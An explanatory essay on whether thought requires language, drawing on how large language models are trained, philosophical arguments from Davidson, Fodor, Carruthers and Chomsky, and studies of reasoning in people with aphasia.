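# Does thinking require language? What brains and large language models show

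## The question and the terms it turns on

Philosophers have long asked whether thinking requires language, and psychologists and neuroscientists now study the question experimentally. One answer is that people reason in the words of a natural language such as English, and could reason little or not at all without them. Charles Darwin leaned toward this view in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he wrote that a long train of thought needs words, as a long calculation needs figures or algebra (quoted in Rothschild 2025, *Language and Thought*). The rival answer is that people reason in some other form and use language mainly to communicate their conclusions. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) defend this answer in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They grant that the two views are compatible, since a language could serve both purposes.

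Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have "reinvigorated this old question" (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025, *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*). These models learn mostly from text, by predicting what comes next, yet they solve problems that people solve by thinking. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks, according to *Наздогнав людей* (InternetUA, 2026). Four months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released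 the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) noted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages.

Few specialists expected this. Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive scientist at MIT and a leading defender of the view that thought does not need language, said in *The cost of thinking* (2025), an MIT news article, that until recently she had thought reasoning in neural networks was a long way off. Some researchers now argue from machines to people. If training on text can produce a system that solves such problems, they reason, language may do more for human thought than cognitive scientists had supposed. Others argue from people to machines,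 and doubt that a system trained on language can think if human thought does not depend on language. Either argument can go wrong at the start if it is unclear what the words "language" and "thought" cover.

### Language and thought

In this report, language means a natural language, spoken or signed, which consists of words, their meanings and the rules for combining them. Speech is only one way of expressing it, so a person who loses their voice has not lost language. The definition excludes other systems of symbols, such as numerals, algebra, chess notation and programming languages. The word "nine" is therefore part of English, but the numeral 9 is not. Fedorenko and colleagues stress this difference because symbols might help people think even if words do not.

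Thought means knowledge of the world and reasoning over that knowledge, which includes drawing inferences and making predictions. For example, Rothschild told a chatbot in 2024 that a roll of toilet paper sat on a table with one leg an inch too short, and asked what would happen. The model answered that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off. Anyone who reaches that conclusion has used knowledge of tables, rolls and gravity to predict something the question did not state. Some reasoning stays within one subject, such as how objects fall or what a friend believes. Some combines several subjects, and some, as in a logic puzzle, is about no particular subject.

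The definition of a thought is imprecise. In Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026), Fedorenko calls the matter "tricky" because some thoughts are half-formed, more like partial intuitions than clearly defined ideas. Her working test for a discrete thought is whether one can translate it into symbols, either a sentence or a small piece of a computer program. A thought can pass this test without having been a sentence beforehand. The "language of thought" is a proposed mental code with parts and rules for combining them, distinct from any language that people speak or sign. Fedorenko believes the name has led many people to conflate language and thinking.

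This definition does not imply consciousness. Rothschild counts a system as reasoning if it draws reasonable inferences "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out", regardless of what inner life it has, if any. Readers who hold that only a being with experiences or intentions can think will find this too weak. Their objection is serious, but it concerns what minds are, and evidence about the role of language is mostly irrelevant to it.

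### Medium, training data and channel

Language can enter into thinking in three quite different ways, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

It can be the medium, the thing a system computes in. Someone who works out a date by saying silently "Tuesday is the third, so the next Tuesday is the tenth" seems to be using words in this way. ("Seems", because the silent sentence might accompany the calculation without doing any of the work.)

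Language can be training data, which is what a system learns from. Most people know that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because they read it or a teacher told them, and very few have done the experiment.

Language can also be a channel that carries information into and out of the mind. A chess player might choose a move and then say "knight to f3" to an opponent over the telephone. The words convey the move, but they may have played no part in finding it. Fedorenko describes this role in Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025), where she calls language a code for converting between a thought and a sequence of words.

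Language can help someone learn a skill without being the medium in which they later use it. A cook may learn a dish from a written recipe and afterwards judge it entirely by smell. Lupyan and colleagues think that language transforms human cognition, but add that this does not imply that "the medium of thinking or perceiving is linguistic". Their claim is about what people gain from learning a language and using its ready-made abstractions, so most of it would hold even if nobody thought in English.

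For a large language model, text is fairly clearly the main training data and the usual channel, but the medium is harder to identify. The model does a great deal of arithmetic to turn input text into output text, and recent models also write out intermediate steps that become part of their input.

### Four ways in which the claims differ

"Language matters for thought" can mean many things, and Fedorenko and colleagues sort the claims along four dimensions.

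Versions of the claim that thinking requires language differ in how much of thought they cover. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Michael Dummett tied language to all propositional thought, meaning every thought that could be true or false, such as the thought that it is raining. Another philosopher, Peter Carruthers, proposed more narrowly that language is what allows people to combine information from separate domains.

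Claims that language matters to thinking also differ in how much it is supposed to matter. It might be necessary, so that a person without it could not have the thought. Or it might only help a person do faster or more accurately what they could still do without it, as pencil and paper help with long division.

Proposals about language's role in thought also differ in which features of language they appeal to. Some appeal to words and syntax, which all languages share, and others to features that vary between languages, such as whether a language has a word for some concept or marks some distinction in its grammar. In one much-discussed case, speakers in some Aboriginal communities in Australia use north, south, east and west where an English speaker would say "left" and "right". Some researchers hold that this habit changes how the speakers construct space and time. When Nautilus asked Fedorenko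 about this, she replied that many people confuse language with culture, which she thinks strongly affects cognition.

The last dimension is timing. Language might be needed, or useful, while a child is learning to think in a certain way, but not afterwards. For example, children may need number words to grasp exact quantities above three or so, even if adults who have the concept can calculate without them. An adult who still reasons well after losing language to a stroke is evidence against claims that the mature brain needs language to reason. But that adult grew up with language, so the case doesn't show how well a child could learn to reason without it.

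One person who reasons without language would refute the claim that all thought requires it. The weaker claim that language makes some tasks easier for some people is almost impossible to refute until its defenders say which tasks, and by what mechanism. This is partly why opponents in the debate can agree on more than they appear to. Rothschild argues that language makes general inference far more tractable, and considers this compatible with Fedorenko and colleagues' statement that language is not necessary for any form of thought tested so far. They disagree about whether language produces the sophistication of human thinking. Fedorenko and colleagues hold that language only reflects it, while Rothschild takes the success of language models as a reason to suspect that language produces a fair amount of it.

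### Necessary and sufficient

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. Rain is sufficient to wet an uncovered street but not necessary, because a burst pipe can also wet it. Fuel is necessary for running a petrol car but not sufficient, because the car won't start with a flat battery. The two properties are independent, so someone could know that a street can get wet without rain and still not know whether rain would wet it.

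Fedorenko and colleagues test whether language is necessary for thought by checking whether people who have lost language can still think, and whether it is sufficient by checking whether intact language always comes with intact thought. They conclude from patient studies and brain scans that language is neither necessary nor sufficient. Such a pair of findings, in which each ability can fail while the other survives, is called a double dissociation.

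"Sufficient" has at least three meanings in this debate. Fedorenko and colleagues ask whether an intact command of language guarantees the ability to think. Alan Turing's 1950 test concerns whether fluent conversation is sufficient evidence of thinking. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume "good at language -> good at thought", and they warn equally against the reverse, concluding from poor reasoning that a system must be poor at language. Roboticists at Brown University (2026) likewise reject the idea that language without a body is a sufficient test for intelligence. The third meaning is whether learning from enough language is sufficient to produce a system that can think. Patients who speak fluently but reason badly are evidence against the guarantee, and they weaken the case for treating fluency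 as evidence of thinking. They have little bearing on the claim about training, because nobody tried to produce their reasoning by training them on text.

Mahowald and colleagues separate fluency from thinking by distinguishing formal competence, which is knowing a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, which is being able to use the language in the world. Rothschild imagines a machine with only formal competence. When asked why different American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and roughly on topic, but it doesn't answer the question.

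### How a large language model is built

Developers first split text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. An English word is usually one to three tokens. The model's task is to predict the next token. Given "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", it should assign a high probability to "dog".

Software turns each token into a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the lists it receives, using numbers called weights that are fixed once training ends, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers computed for a particular piece of text are the model's internal activations, and they change with the input. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation for one token draw on other tokens, so "bank" produces different activations after "river" than after "savings". The last layer produces a probability for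 every token in the vocabulary.

At the start the weights are random and the predictions worthless. Training improves them by measuring the error on each prediction, normally as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

error = −ln p(next token)

If the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.01, the error is about 4.6; at 0.8 it is about 0.22. After each batch of text, an algorithm nudges all the weights in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about the world, but whatever lowers the error can end up in the weights. Lupyan and colleagues point out that a model can learn to follow "Good" with "morning" from little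 more than how often one follows the other. Other predictions require more than word frequencies. For example, being able to add helps a model predict what comes after "48 plus 76 equals".

To produce text, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again.

After pre-training, a model can continue a document but is not yet much good at answering questions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of the behaviour they want. They also collect people's judgements of its outputs and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more probable. For mathematics and programming, a program can replace the human judges. The model makes many attempts at a problem, the program checks the answers, and the developers' training process adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to correct ones. "The models explore the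 problem space themselves", says Andrea de Varda, a researcher in Fedorenko's laboratory, in the MIT article. This stage trains the model to produce correct answers rather than to predict what a human author wrote next.

Training of this kind encourages a model to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube". A model that wrote out its steps checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and correctly answered "coffee bean".

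The name "language model" has become a little too narrow. Developers now train leading models on pictures and audio as well as text, and the text includes large amounts of computer code, which is not a natural language. Still, written language remains the core of what most of them learn from, and a popular argument relies on this. In a 2025 essay for The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, Benjamin Riley wrote that neuroscience has found human thinking to be largely separate from language. Because large language models only model language, he argued, there is little reason to expect that better ones will ever think as people do.

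## Philosophical views on what thoughts are made of

If human thinking is largely separate from language, as Riley's argument assumes, people must think in something else, and nobody has established what. Fedorenko and colleagues list as an open question whether thinking uses symbols, the graded activity of neural networks, or some mixture. Philosophers have mostly approached the question by asking what thoughts must be like, given that they can be false and that the number a person can have seems unlimited.

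### Belief and the concept of belief

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that thought needs natural language. It concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson (1975) took up Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a squirrel through a wood and barks at the wrong tree. Most people would happily say that the dog believes the squirrel is up there. Davidson denied it. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs the main argument in three steps:

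1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.

It follows that a creature without language believes, hopes and fears nothing, however clever its behaviour.

Step 2 looks odd, since a toddler seems to believe things without ever thinking about belief. Davidson defended it with an example about surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then find the pocket empty. To be surprised, I must notice that my belief was false, which requires the idea of a belief that can be false. He defended step 3 with what he called triangulation, in which two people react to the same object and to each other's reactions. In his view, only such exchanges give either person the idea of a world that exists independently of how it seems.

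Roskies replies that the argument works only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning partway through. One possible meaning is understanding that someone else can hold a false belief. Most developmental psychologists think that children lack this understanding until about four, yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be perverse to deny that they have beliefs, so step 2 fails. If infants do understand false beliefs before they can talk, as some experiments suggest, step 3 fails instead.

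On a weaker reading, the concept requires only a sense that the world can differ from what one took it to be. Davidson's remarks about surprise fit this reading better, but creatures without language seem to have that sense. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if only one toy was there. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. Roskies sees no reason why triangulation should require speech rather than some other joint activity.

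A defender of Davidson could answer that a long look proves little, because some process in the infant's brain might register a mismatch without the infant thinking about what it had believed. Roskies also grants that there is no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs to one another, although some apes and monkeys keep track of what a rival can see. But Davidson still needs a reason why believing something requires the ability to attribute beliefs, and Roskies finds none in his work.

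Davidson also argued that beliefs have definite content, which only language could supply. If a dog chases a cat up a maple, we cannot say whether it believes that the cat went up the maple or merely up the tree. Roskies answers that this would show that belief requires language only if nothing but language could have definite content. Human beliefs are also probably not all so definite.

Even if Davidson were right about who can have beliefs, that would leave open what beliefs are made of. A fluent speaker might still reason entirely in some non-verbal form.

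### Sentences as a common code within the mind

In *The cognitive functions of language*, Peter Carruthers (2002) contrasts two conceptions of language. On the "communicative" conception, which he attributes to most cognitive scientists, language only conveys thoughts. On the "cognitive" conception, it also has a direct role in thinking. Carruthers defends a moderate version of the cognitive conception. He rejects as too strong both the view that thought is conceptually impossible without language and the view that all human conceptual thinking happens to take place in language.

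Carruthers's own version assumes that the mind is a set of specialised systems, or modules, for things like the layout of a space or the properties of objects. In his *Author's Response* to critics, he argues that a system that had to draw on everything a person believes would face an unmanageable number of combinations, so each system must work without access to most of the information in the rest of the mind. This leaves the question of how people combine information from two modules in a single thought. In an earlier chapter, *Thinking in language?*, he had proposed that sentences do this, serving as a lingua franca between systems that otherwise could not exchange information.

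His main evidence came from experiments by Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues in 1999. Adults stood in a rectangular room with one coloured wall, saw someone hide an object in a corner, and then turned round with their eyes closed until they were disoriented. The shape of the room narrowed the search to two diagonally opposite corners, and only the coloured wall distinguished them. Adults normally combined the two cues. When they had to repeat a stream of speech as they heard it, they often went to the wrong corner of the two. They did much better when they clapped along to a rhythm instead. Keeping the language system busy apparently stopped them from forming the thought "left of the blue wall".

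The Australian philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie accept that language helps people combine such information, but in *Radical connectionism* (2002) they argue that thinking never uses an internal symbolic medium, even when words take part in it. On their account, a word is a signal that people learn to use on themselves as well as on others. Silently saying "left", for example, might direct attention to one side of the wall without the thought consisting of that word or any other. As the paper's subtitle puts it, people think with words, not in them. Andy Clark similarly describes language, in a passage quoted by Wheeler, as a tool that "alters the nature of the computational tasks" in solving a problem.

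The experiment doesn't distinguish between these accounts, because occupying the language system would impair thinking equally whether language is a medium of thought or a tool for it. It does count against the view that language is only for communication, if repeating speech interferes with language and not with a more general capacity such as attention. Fedorenko and colleagues doubt even this conclusion, since some people with severe aphasia can still combine the kind of information Carruthers had in mind.

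### A code that nobody speaks

Like Carruthers, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thought needs a medium with the structure of sentences, but he argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that this medium is an inner code and not a natural language. His best-known arguments start from two properties that thought seems to share with language.

One is productivity. English has no longest sentence, because anyone can put a sentence S inside "she said that S" and repeat the step. The number of possible thoughts seems unlimited too, and a finite brain cannot store infinitely many thoughts, so it must build them from a limited set of parts. For example, with ten names and five verbs such as "loves", the single rule "name, verb, name" yields 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 thoughts, and allowing one thought inside another removes the limit.

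The other property is systematicity. *Language as an instrument of thought* (Asoulin, 2016) gives the standard example that anyone who can understand "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". A tourist who has memorised sentences from a phrase book might know only one of them, but a speaker of the language understands both, because speakers represent the sentence as a structure with a subject, a verb and an object, in which Mary and John can swap places. Fodor held that thinking works the same way. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. This would be a strange coincidence if each thought were a single unstructured signal, but it is to be expected if both thoughts contain the same symbols for Mary, John and loving in different positions.

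Critics have objected that the theory leads to an infinite regress. If a child understands English by translating it into an inner language, the child would seem to need a further language to understand the inner one, and so on. Fodor answered that nobody has to learn or interpret the inner language. A computer translates a program into machine code, but it does not have to translate the machine code, because its circuits are built to carry it out. Similarly, an inner symbol would have its effects because of how the brain works.

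This stops the regress. But if learning the word "carburettor" means pairing it with something in the inner code, the learner must already have an inner symbol for carburettors or be able to assemble one from simpler symbols. Fodor accepted that the inborn stock of concepts must therefore be very large, and many philosophers took this as a reason to reject the theory.

The language of thought also provides an answer to Davidson. Even if having a belief requires something like a sentence, that sentence could be in an inner code, so an animal could have beliefs without speaking to anyone. This does not show that animals have such a code. Asoulin, who accepts Fodor's arguments as applied to people, finds little evidence that animal thought is productive or systematic, though it is impressive in other ways.

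### Thinking without sentences

Many people report that they think in pictures. Roskies points out that imagery could explain Wynn's result, because an infant would only need to picture two toys behind the screen and compare the picture with what it sees. Images suit such comparisons, but it is hard to see how a picture could determine the content of a more abstract thought. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that a drawing of an old man walking up a steep path with a stick could equally show him sliding backwards down the hill. Pictures also have no obvious way to represent that something is not the case, or that one thing will happen if another does.

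The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people reason with mental models, which are more abstract than pictures. Told that the fork is to the left of the plate and the plate is to the left of the glass, a person mentally arranges the three objects in a row and finds that the fork is to the left of the glass, without applying a rule of logic to sentences. This works well for spatial arrangements. Like pictures, however, the models have difficulty representing negation, so Johnson-Laird added a symbol for "not". The theory therefore needs at least one element that looks like part of a language.

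According to O'Brien and Opie's radical connectionism, a thought is a pattern of activity spread over many simple units, such as the brain's neurons or the artificial ones in a language model, rather than a sentence or a picture. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that connectionist networks do not explain systematicity. Suppose a network represents Mary by the numbers (1, 0) and John by (0, 1), and represents a thought about both by adding them. Then "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" both come out as (1, 1), which doesn't show who loves whom.

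Paul Smolensky answered with a method for combining each person with a role. In this example, (1, 0) also stands for the role of lover and (0, 1) for the role of beloved. The method multiplies every number in a role by every number in the person who fills it, then adds the two resulting lists position by position. This gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for "Mary loves John" and (0, 1, 1, 0) for "John loves Mary", so the two thoughts are distinct even though they are made from the same people and roles.

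Fodor's side replied that a network of this kind just builds a language of thought out of neurons. Smolensky disagreed, because the ingredients are not separate symbols that the network processes one by one. This disagreement is partly about what to call a symbol. Still, the example shows that a system can keep track of structure without storing anything that looks like a sentence, so we can't conclude that a brain's or network's thoughts lack parts just because we see no sentences in it.

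### Is language for thinking?

Noam Chomsky, the linguist who founded generative grammar, has long argued that language is primarily an instrument of thought and that speaking is a secondary use of it. His evidence comes mainly from sentence structure. In "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", "instinctively" goes with the main verb, "swim", although "fly" is nearer. The rule depends on structure rather than distance. Asoulin argues that a rule based on distance would be easier for a listener to apply, so a system designed for communication should have used one.

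*Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* (Watumull, 2024) quotes Chomsky and Robert Berwick making a similar point about questions. In "which cat did Alice see", the phrase "which cat" is also the object of "see", so the mind represents it in both places. Listeners would have less to work out if speakers pronounced it twice, "which cat did Alice see which cat". Because speakers pronounce it only once, Berwick and Chomsky conclude that language sacrifices ease of use for economy of computation. The example is less decisive than they suggest, because leaving out a phrase also saves the speaker effort, and a good system for communication has to balance the speaker's effort against the listener's.

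Asoulin distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the claim that language is an instrument of thought. The weak version is that people use language mainly to express thoughts. The strong version, which he defends, is that language gives structure to some thoughts that would be impossible without it. He illustrates the strong version with a thought experiment by the linguist Tanya Reinhart, in which an imaginary ape has all of our concepts and our logic but no language faculty. Reinhart argues that the ape still could not reason as we do, because logic operates on whole propositions and the ape cannot combine its concepts into propositions.

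Asoulin, however, uses "language" to mean the mechanism that builds nested structures, before they receive sounds or signs. He denies that English or any other natural language is the medium of thought, or that thought in general requires one. His view is therefore much closer to Fodor's than its name suggests. The imaginary ape would fail because it has no way to combine concepts, but the thought experiment gives no reason why only a language faculty could provide one.

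In a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull goes further, arguing that language "creates thoughts" and that communicating them is optional. He rejects the evidence from patients and brain scans using Chomsky's distinction between competence (what a person knows) and performance (how they can use it). Some people with normal language cannot read, but nobody concludes that humans evolved a separate faculty for reading. Similarly, he argues, a patient who can do arithmetic but cannot produce sentences may have lost one use of language but kept the underlying knowledge.

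That is a fair warning about how much to conclude from a single failed test. But Fedorenko and colleagues rely on patients who have trouble with both words and grammar, in understanding as well as in speaking, and whose deficits go beyond perception and movement. If all of this can fail while the underlying competence survives, it's hard to say what would count as losing the competence. Watumull also extends "language" to a general capacity whose elements may be words, musical notes or numbers, so a patient who solves equations is using language by definition. He writes that "no psychological or neurobiological experiment can falsify" what we learn from introspection about articulating and creating a thought. This protects his thesis from the evidence, but the thesis then has little bearing on whether people need English, or any other natural language, to reason.

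### Evidence that communication has shaped languages

Fedorenko and colleagues answer the Chomskyan case with evidence that languages are rather good for communicating. The sounds of a language tend to differ clearly from one another, which helps listeners tell them apart in noise. Frequent words tend to be short. Words for relatives are few enough to learn but precise enough to be useful, and making a language's kinship terms much simpler would usually lose information.

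Their clearest example is word order. Two words have a dependency if they combine directly in the meaning of the sentence. In "Lana ate five apples", "five" and "apples" have a dependency, but "Lana" and "five" do not. The length of a dependency is 1 for neighbouring words and grows by 1 with each word in between. Long dependencies make a sentence harder to produce and understand, presumably because people must keep the earlier word in mind until the later one arrives.

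In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", seven dependencies join neighbouring words, such as "Alfred" and "said", and have length 1. Three have length 2: "that" with "gave", "gave" with "to", and "monkeys" with "wanted". The total length is 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13. Fedorenko and colleagues compare this word order with three others for the same sentence, which the table illustrates with English words.

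| Position of the verb | Position of "to" | Example | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before its object | Before its noun | Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas | 13 |
| After its object | After its noun | bananas who wanted monkeys to pizza Zoe gave that Alfred said | 15 |
| Before its object | After its noun | Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza monkeys who wanted bananas to | 20 |
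| After its object | Before its noun | to bananas who wanted monkeys pizza Zoe gave that Alfred said | 22 |

English has the order in the first row, and Japanese has the type of order in the second. The mixed orders in the last two rows are rare among the world's languages. In the last one, "to" is four words from "monkeys" and seven from "gave", so those two dependencies make up half of the total of 22. Ordinary usage shows the same preference. In large collections of text from 37 languages, dependencies are shorter on average than they would be if each sentence kept its structure but had its words shuffled.

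This is consistent with Chomsky's point about the eagles, because the rules of a grammar can refer to structure alone while speakers and languages still favour the permitted word orders that keep related words close together. But it undermines the inference that a system with rules based on structure is poorly suited to communication.

The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from ambiguity. "John said Bill left yesterday" can mean that Bill left yesterday or that John spoke yesterday. Chomsky argues that a system designed for communication would avoid such sentences. Asoulin adds that they are side effects of the way the mind builds structure, and cause trouble only when someone has to understand them. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that thoughts do not seem to be ambiguous. The speaker knows which meaning is intended, so ambiguity would be surprising in a medium of thought. Ambiguity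 is useful in communication because context usually makes the meaning clear and speakers can reuse short, easy words. A language without ambiguity would need a far larger vocabulary and longer sentences. One language constructed to remove ambiguity proved too complicated for people to learn.

The second reading of ambiguity seems more convincing to me because it explains why ambiguity is so common, and Asoulin mentions such explanations only in a footnote without answering them. Some of the evidence on efficiency favours communication less clearly, since short dependencies would also reduce the memory load on someone talking silently to themselves. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that some of the properties they describe have other possible explanations.

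Even if communication explains all of these features, language could still play a part in thinking. A trait that evolved for one reason can later come to serve another, which biologists call exaptation, and Fedorenko and colleagues cite this possibility as a reason for caution about the origins of language. Asoulin makes a related point, that we learn little about how language works or what else it does from knowing that it persisted because it helped people cooperate, just as we learn little about how lungs are built from knowing that they persisted because they let animals breathe.

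Several theorists think language serves both communication and thought. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005), in *The nature of the language faculty and its implications*, dispute the claim that the core of language is not an adaptation to communication. Ray Jackendoff had written a few years earlier that language also arose, secondarily, to enhance thought. Carruthers's view requires no more than this. A system that evolved to carry information between people could have come to carry it between parts of one mind. The word order of Japanese or English would be the same whether or not language does this, so finding out requires studying people who reason when language is missing or damaged.

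## Reasoning without language in aphasia and in animals

Aphasia is the loss of language ability through brain damage, most often from a stroke in the left half of the brain. Most adults with aphasia had normal language before the injury, so researchers can ask fairly directly whether a mature mind needs language to reason.

### What a brain injury can show

One adult who reasons well after losing language is enough to refute the claim that mature reasoning always needs language. Scans of healthy people cannot refute it, a researcher interviewed in PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* (2026) explains, because they can show whether language areas take part in a task but not whether the task could be done without them.

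It is much harder to draw a conclusion from people who lose both language and reasoning. A stroke damages whatever the blocked artery supplied, and one artery can supply areas with different functions. For example, 100 strokes near a language area and a separate reasoning area might destroy both areas in 50 people, only the language area in 20, only the reasoning area in 10, and neither in 20. Of the 70 people who lost language, 50 (71%) would reason badly, compared with 10 of the 30 (33%) who kept it. The two losses would be correlated even though neither ability depends on the other in this example. The 20 people who lost only language would show that reasoning doesn't depend on it, but a group average would hide them.

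Such a person is informative only if the language loss is real and the person understood the task without relying on language. Most disputes about actual cases concern these two conditions.

### Three men who could calculate

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues studied three men in their fifties, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had large areas of damage in the left hemisphere. All three had severe agrammatic aphasia, meaning they could barely use grammar to build or understand sentences. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills.

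The researchers established the men's language loss with sentences such as "The man killed the lion", in which the words alone do not show who did what. Each man heard or read a sentence and chose between a picture of that event and a picture with the roles reversed. Half of the sentences were passive, so assuming that the first noun was the one who acted would not help. The men scored between 32 and 49 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50. Each could hold enough items in memory for sentences of this length, so forgetting the start of the sentence did not explain the failures.

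The arithmetic problems needed almost no instructions because the researchers presented them in digits on paper. When a task needed explaining, they added gestures, for example to convey "bigger than".

| Test | Maximum | Expected from guessing | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a spoken word to a picture | 66 | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Naming pictures aloud | 60 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
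| Understanding spoken reversible sentences | 100 | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtraction | 20 | – | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication | 20 | – | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Subtraction in both orders | 40 | – | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Expressions with brackets | 64 | – | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Several of the problems had a structure that the men could not handle in sentences. The problems 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 differ in which number has which role, much like the two sentences about the man and the lion. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. Ignoring the brackets accounted for only four of S.A.'s 19 errors on the bracket problems, one of S.O.'s 12 and two of P.R.'s 21. The men could also solve problems with one set of brackets inside another, such as 50 − [(4 + 7) × 4].

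They were probably not calculating in number words either. S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits only 46% of the time, yet he got 19 of 20 additions right, including some with three-digit numbers. If he had been translating the digits into words and back, he should have made far more mistakes.

Varley and colleagues offer two explanations. Mathematics and language may have separate mechanisms for handling structure, at least in adults. Or they may share one mechanism, which the injury disconnected from language but not from mathematics. Asoulin could accept the shared mechanism, since he uses "language" to mean a general capacity to build structure. In both explanations, the men calculated without putting the problems into English sentences.

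None of the three men had lost language entirely. They all still understood many single words, as the table shows. S.O. also judged correctly whether written sentences were grammatical 35 times out of 40, where guessing would give 20. He had therefore kept some knowledge of grammar, although he could not use it to work out who did what in a sentence.

### Causes and false beliefs

Varley and Michael Siegal had already tested S.A., a retired police officer, on other kinds of reasoning in 2000. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes the method. S.A. saw a card showing an event and pointed to its likely cause among three pictures. For a car that had crashed into a tree, the choices were an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. The researchers explained the task over three practice trials, with the word "Why?" printed on the card, and then gave 15 test items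 without further instructions. S.A. also arranged pictures to tell a sensible story, a standard part of an intelligence test, and scored at the 84th percentile.

The false-belief tests required S.A. to distinguish what another person would believe from what was true. For example, he saw that a pillbox contained buttons and had to indicate what someone who had not looked inside would think was there. To teach the distinction, the researchers had him guess how many balls were in a bag while they showed a card with a thought bubble and the word "think". He then counted the balls while they showed a card with the word "really". On the tests, he made some errors but scored well above chance. A second man with severe agrammatism, M.R., answered all five of his belief questions correctly.

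Some theorists think that people need embedded clauses, such as the one in "she thinks that the box contains pills", to reason about beliefs. Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* with a man known as P.H., who had severe difficulty with embedded clauses in particular. He still reasoned almost perfectly about people's false beliefs, and could also reason about what one person believed about another's belief.

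Adams objects that if the patients understood the questions, they must have understood some language. Varley told him that it often took gestures, drawings and other informal means to get a question across, which would hardly have been necessary if the patients' English had been intact. Adams still worries that, once they had understood, they might have represented the task to themselves in words. This worry is reasonable for the belief tests, which used word cards and relied on a distinction that is hard to mime, but it is weaker for the arithmetic, where patients could see the whole problem in digits on the page.

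Other studies that used few or no words support the same conclusion. Roel Willems and colleagues devised a game in which two players each control a token on a grid of nine squares. Only one player knows where both tokens should end up, and can tell the other only by moving a token. A patient known as S.T. succeeded in about 80% of rounds in either role. Another group gave five people with aphasia a task like the one with the coloured wall that Carruthers relied on, and concluded that combining information about the wall and the shape of the room did not depend on language, though language probably helps.

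Fedorenko and colleagues write that some people with severe aphasia can also plan, use formal logic, reason scientifically and find their way. More recently, Kean (2024) tested whether two people with extensive damage to language areas could discover hidden rules.

### Groups in which reasoning suffers too

S.A. is unusual among people with aphasia. In the early twentieth century, the neurologists Henry Head and Kurt Goldstein held that aphasia impairs more than language, according to *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?* Head thought patients had lost the ability to use symbols, verbal or not, for a purpose.

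The best modern evidence for this kind of view comes from Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*. They analysed records from 81 people with left-hemisphere strokes, 46 of whom had aphasia. Each had taken the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out whether to match cards by the colour, shape or number of the figures on them. The examiner tells them only whether each match is right, and changes the rule without warning after a run of trials. People with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six categories, compared with 4.4 for those without it. Scores correlated with how well people understood speech (0.46), but not reliably with how fluently they spoke or how well they named things.

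The seven people with the worst comprehension had Wernicke's aphasia or a related type, in which speech is fluent but often makes little sense. None of them completed more than one category, while 70% of all the patients completed at least two.

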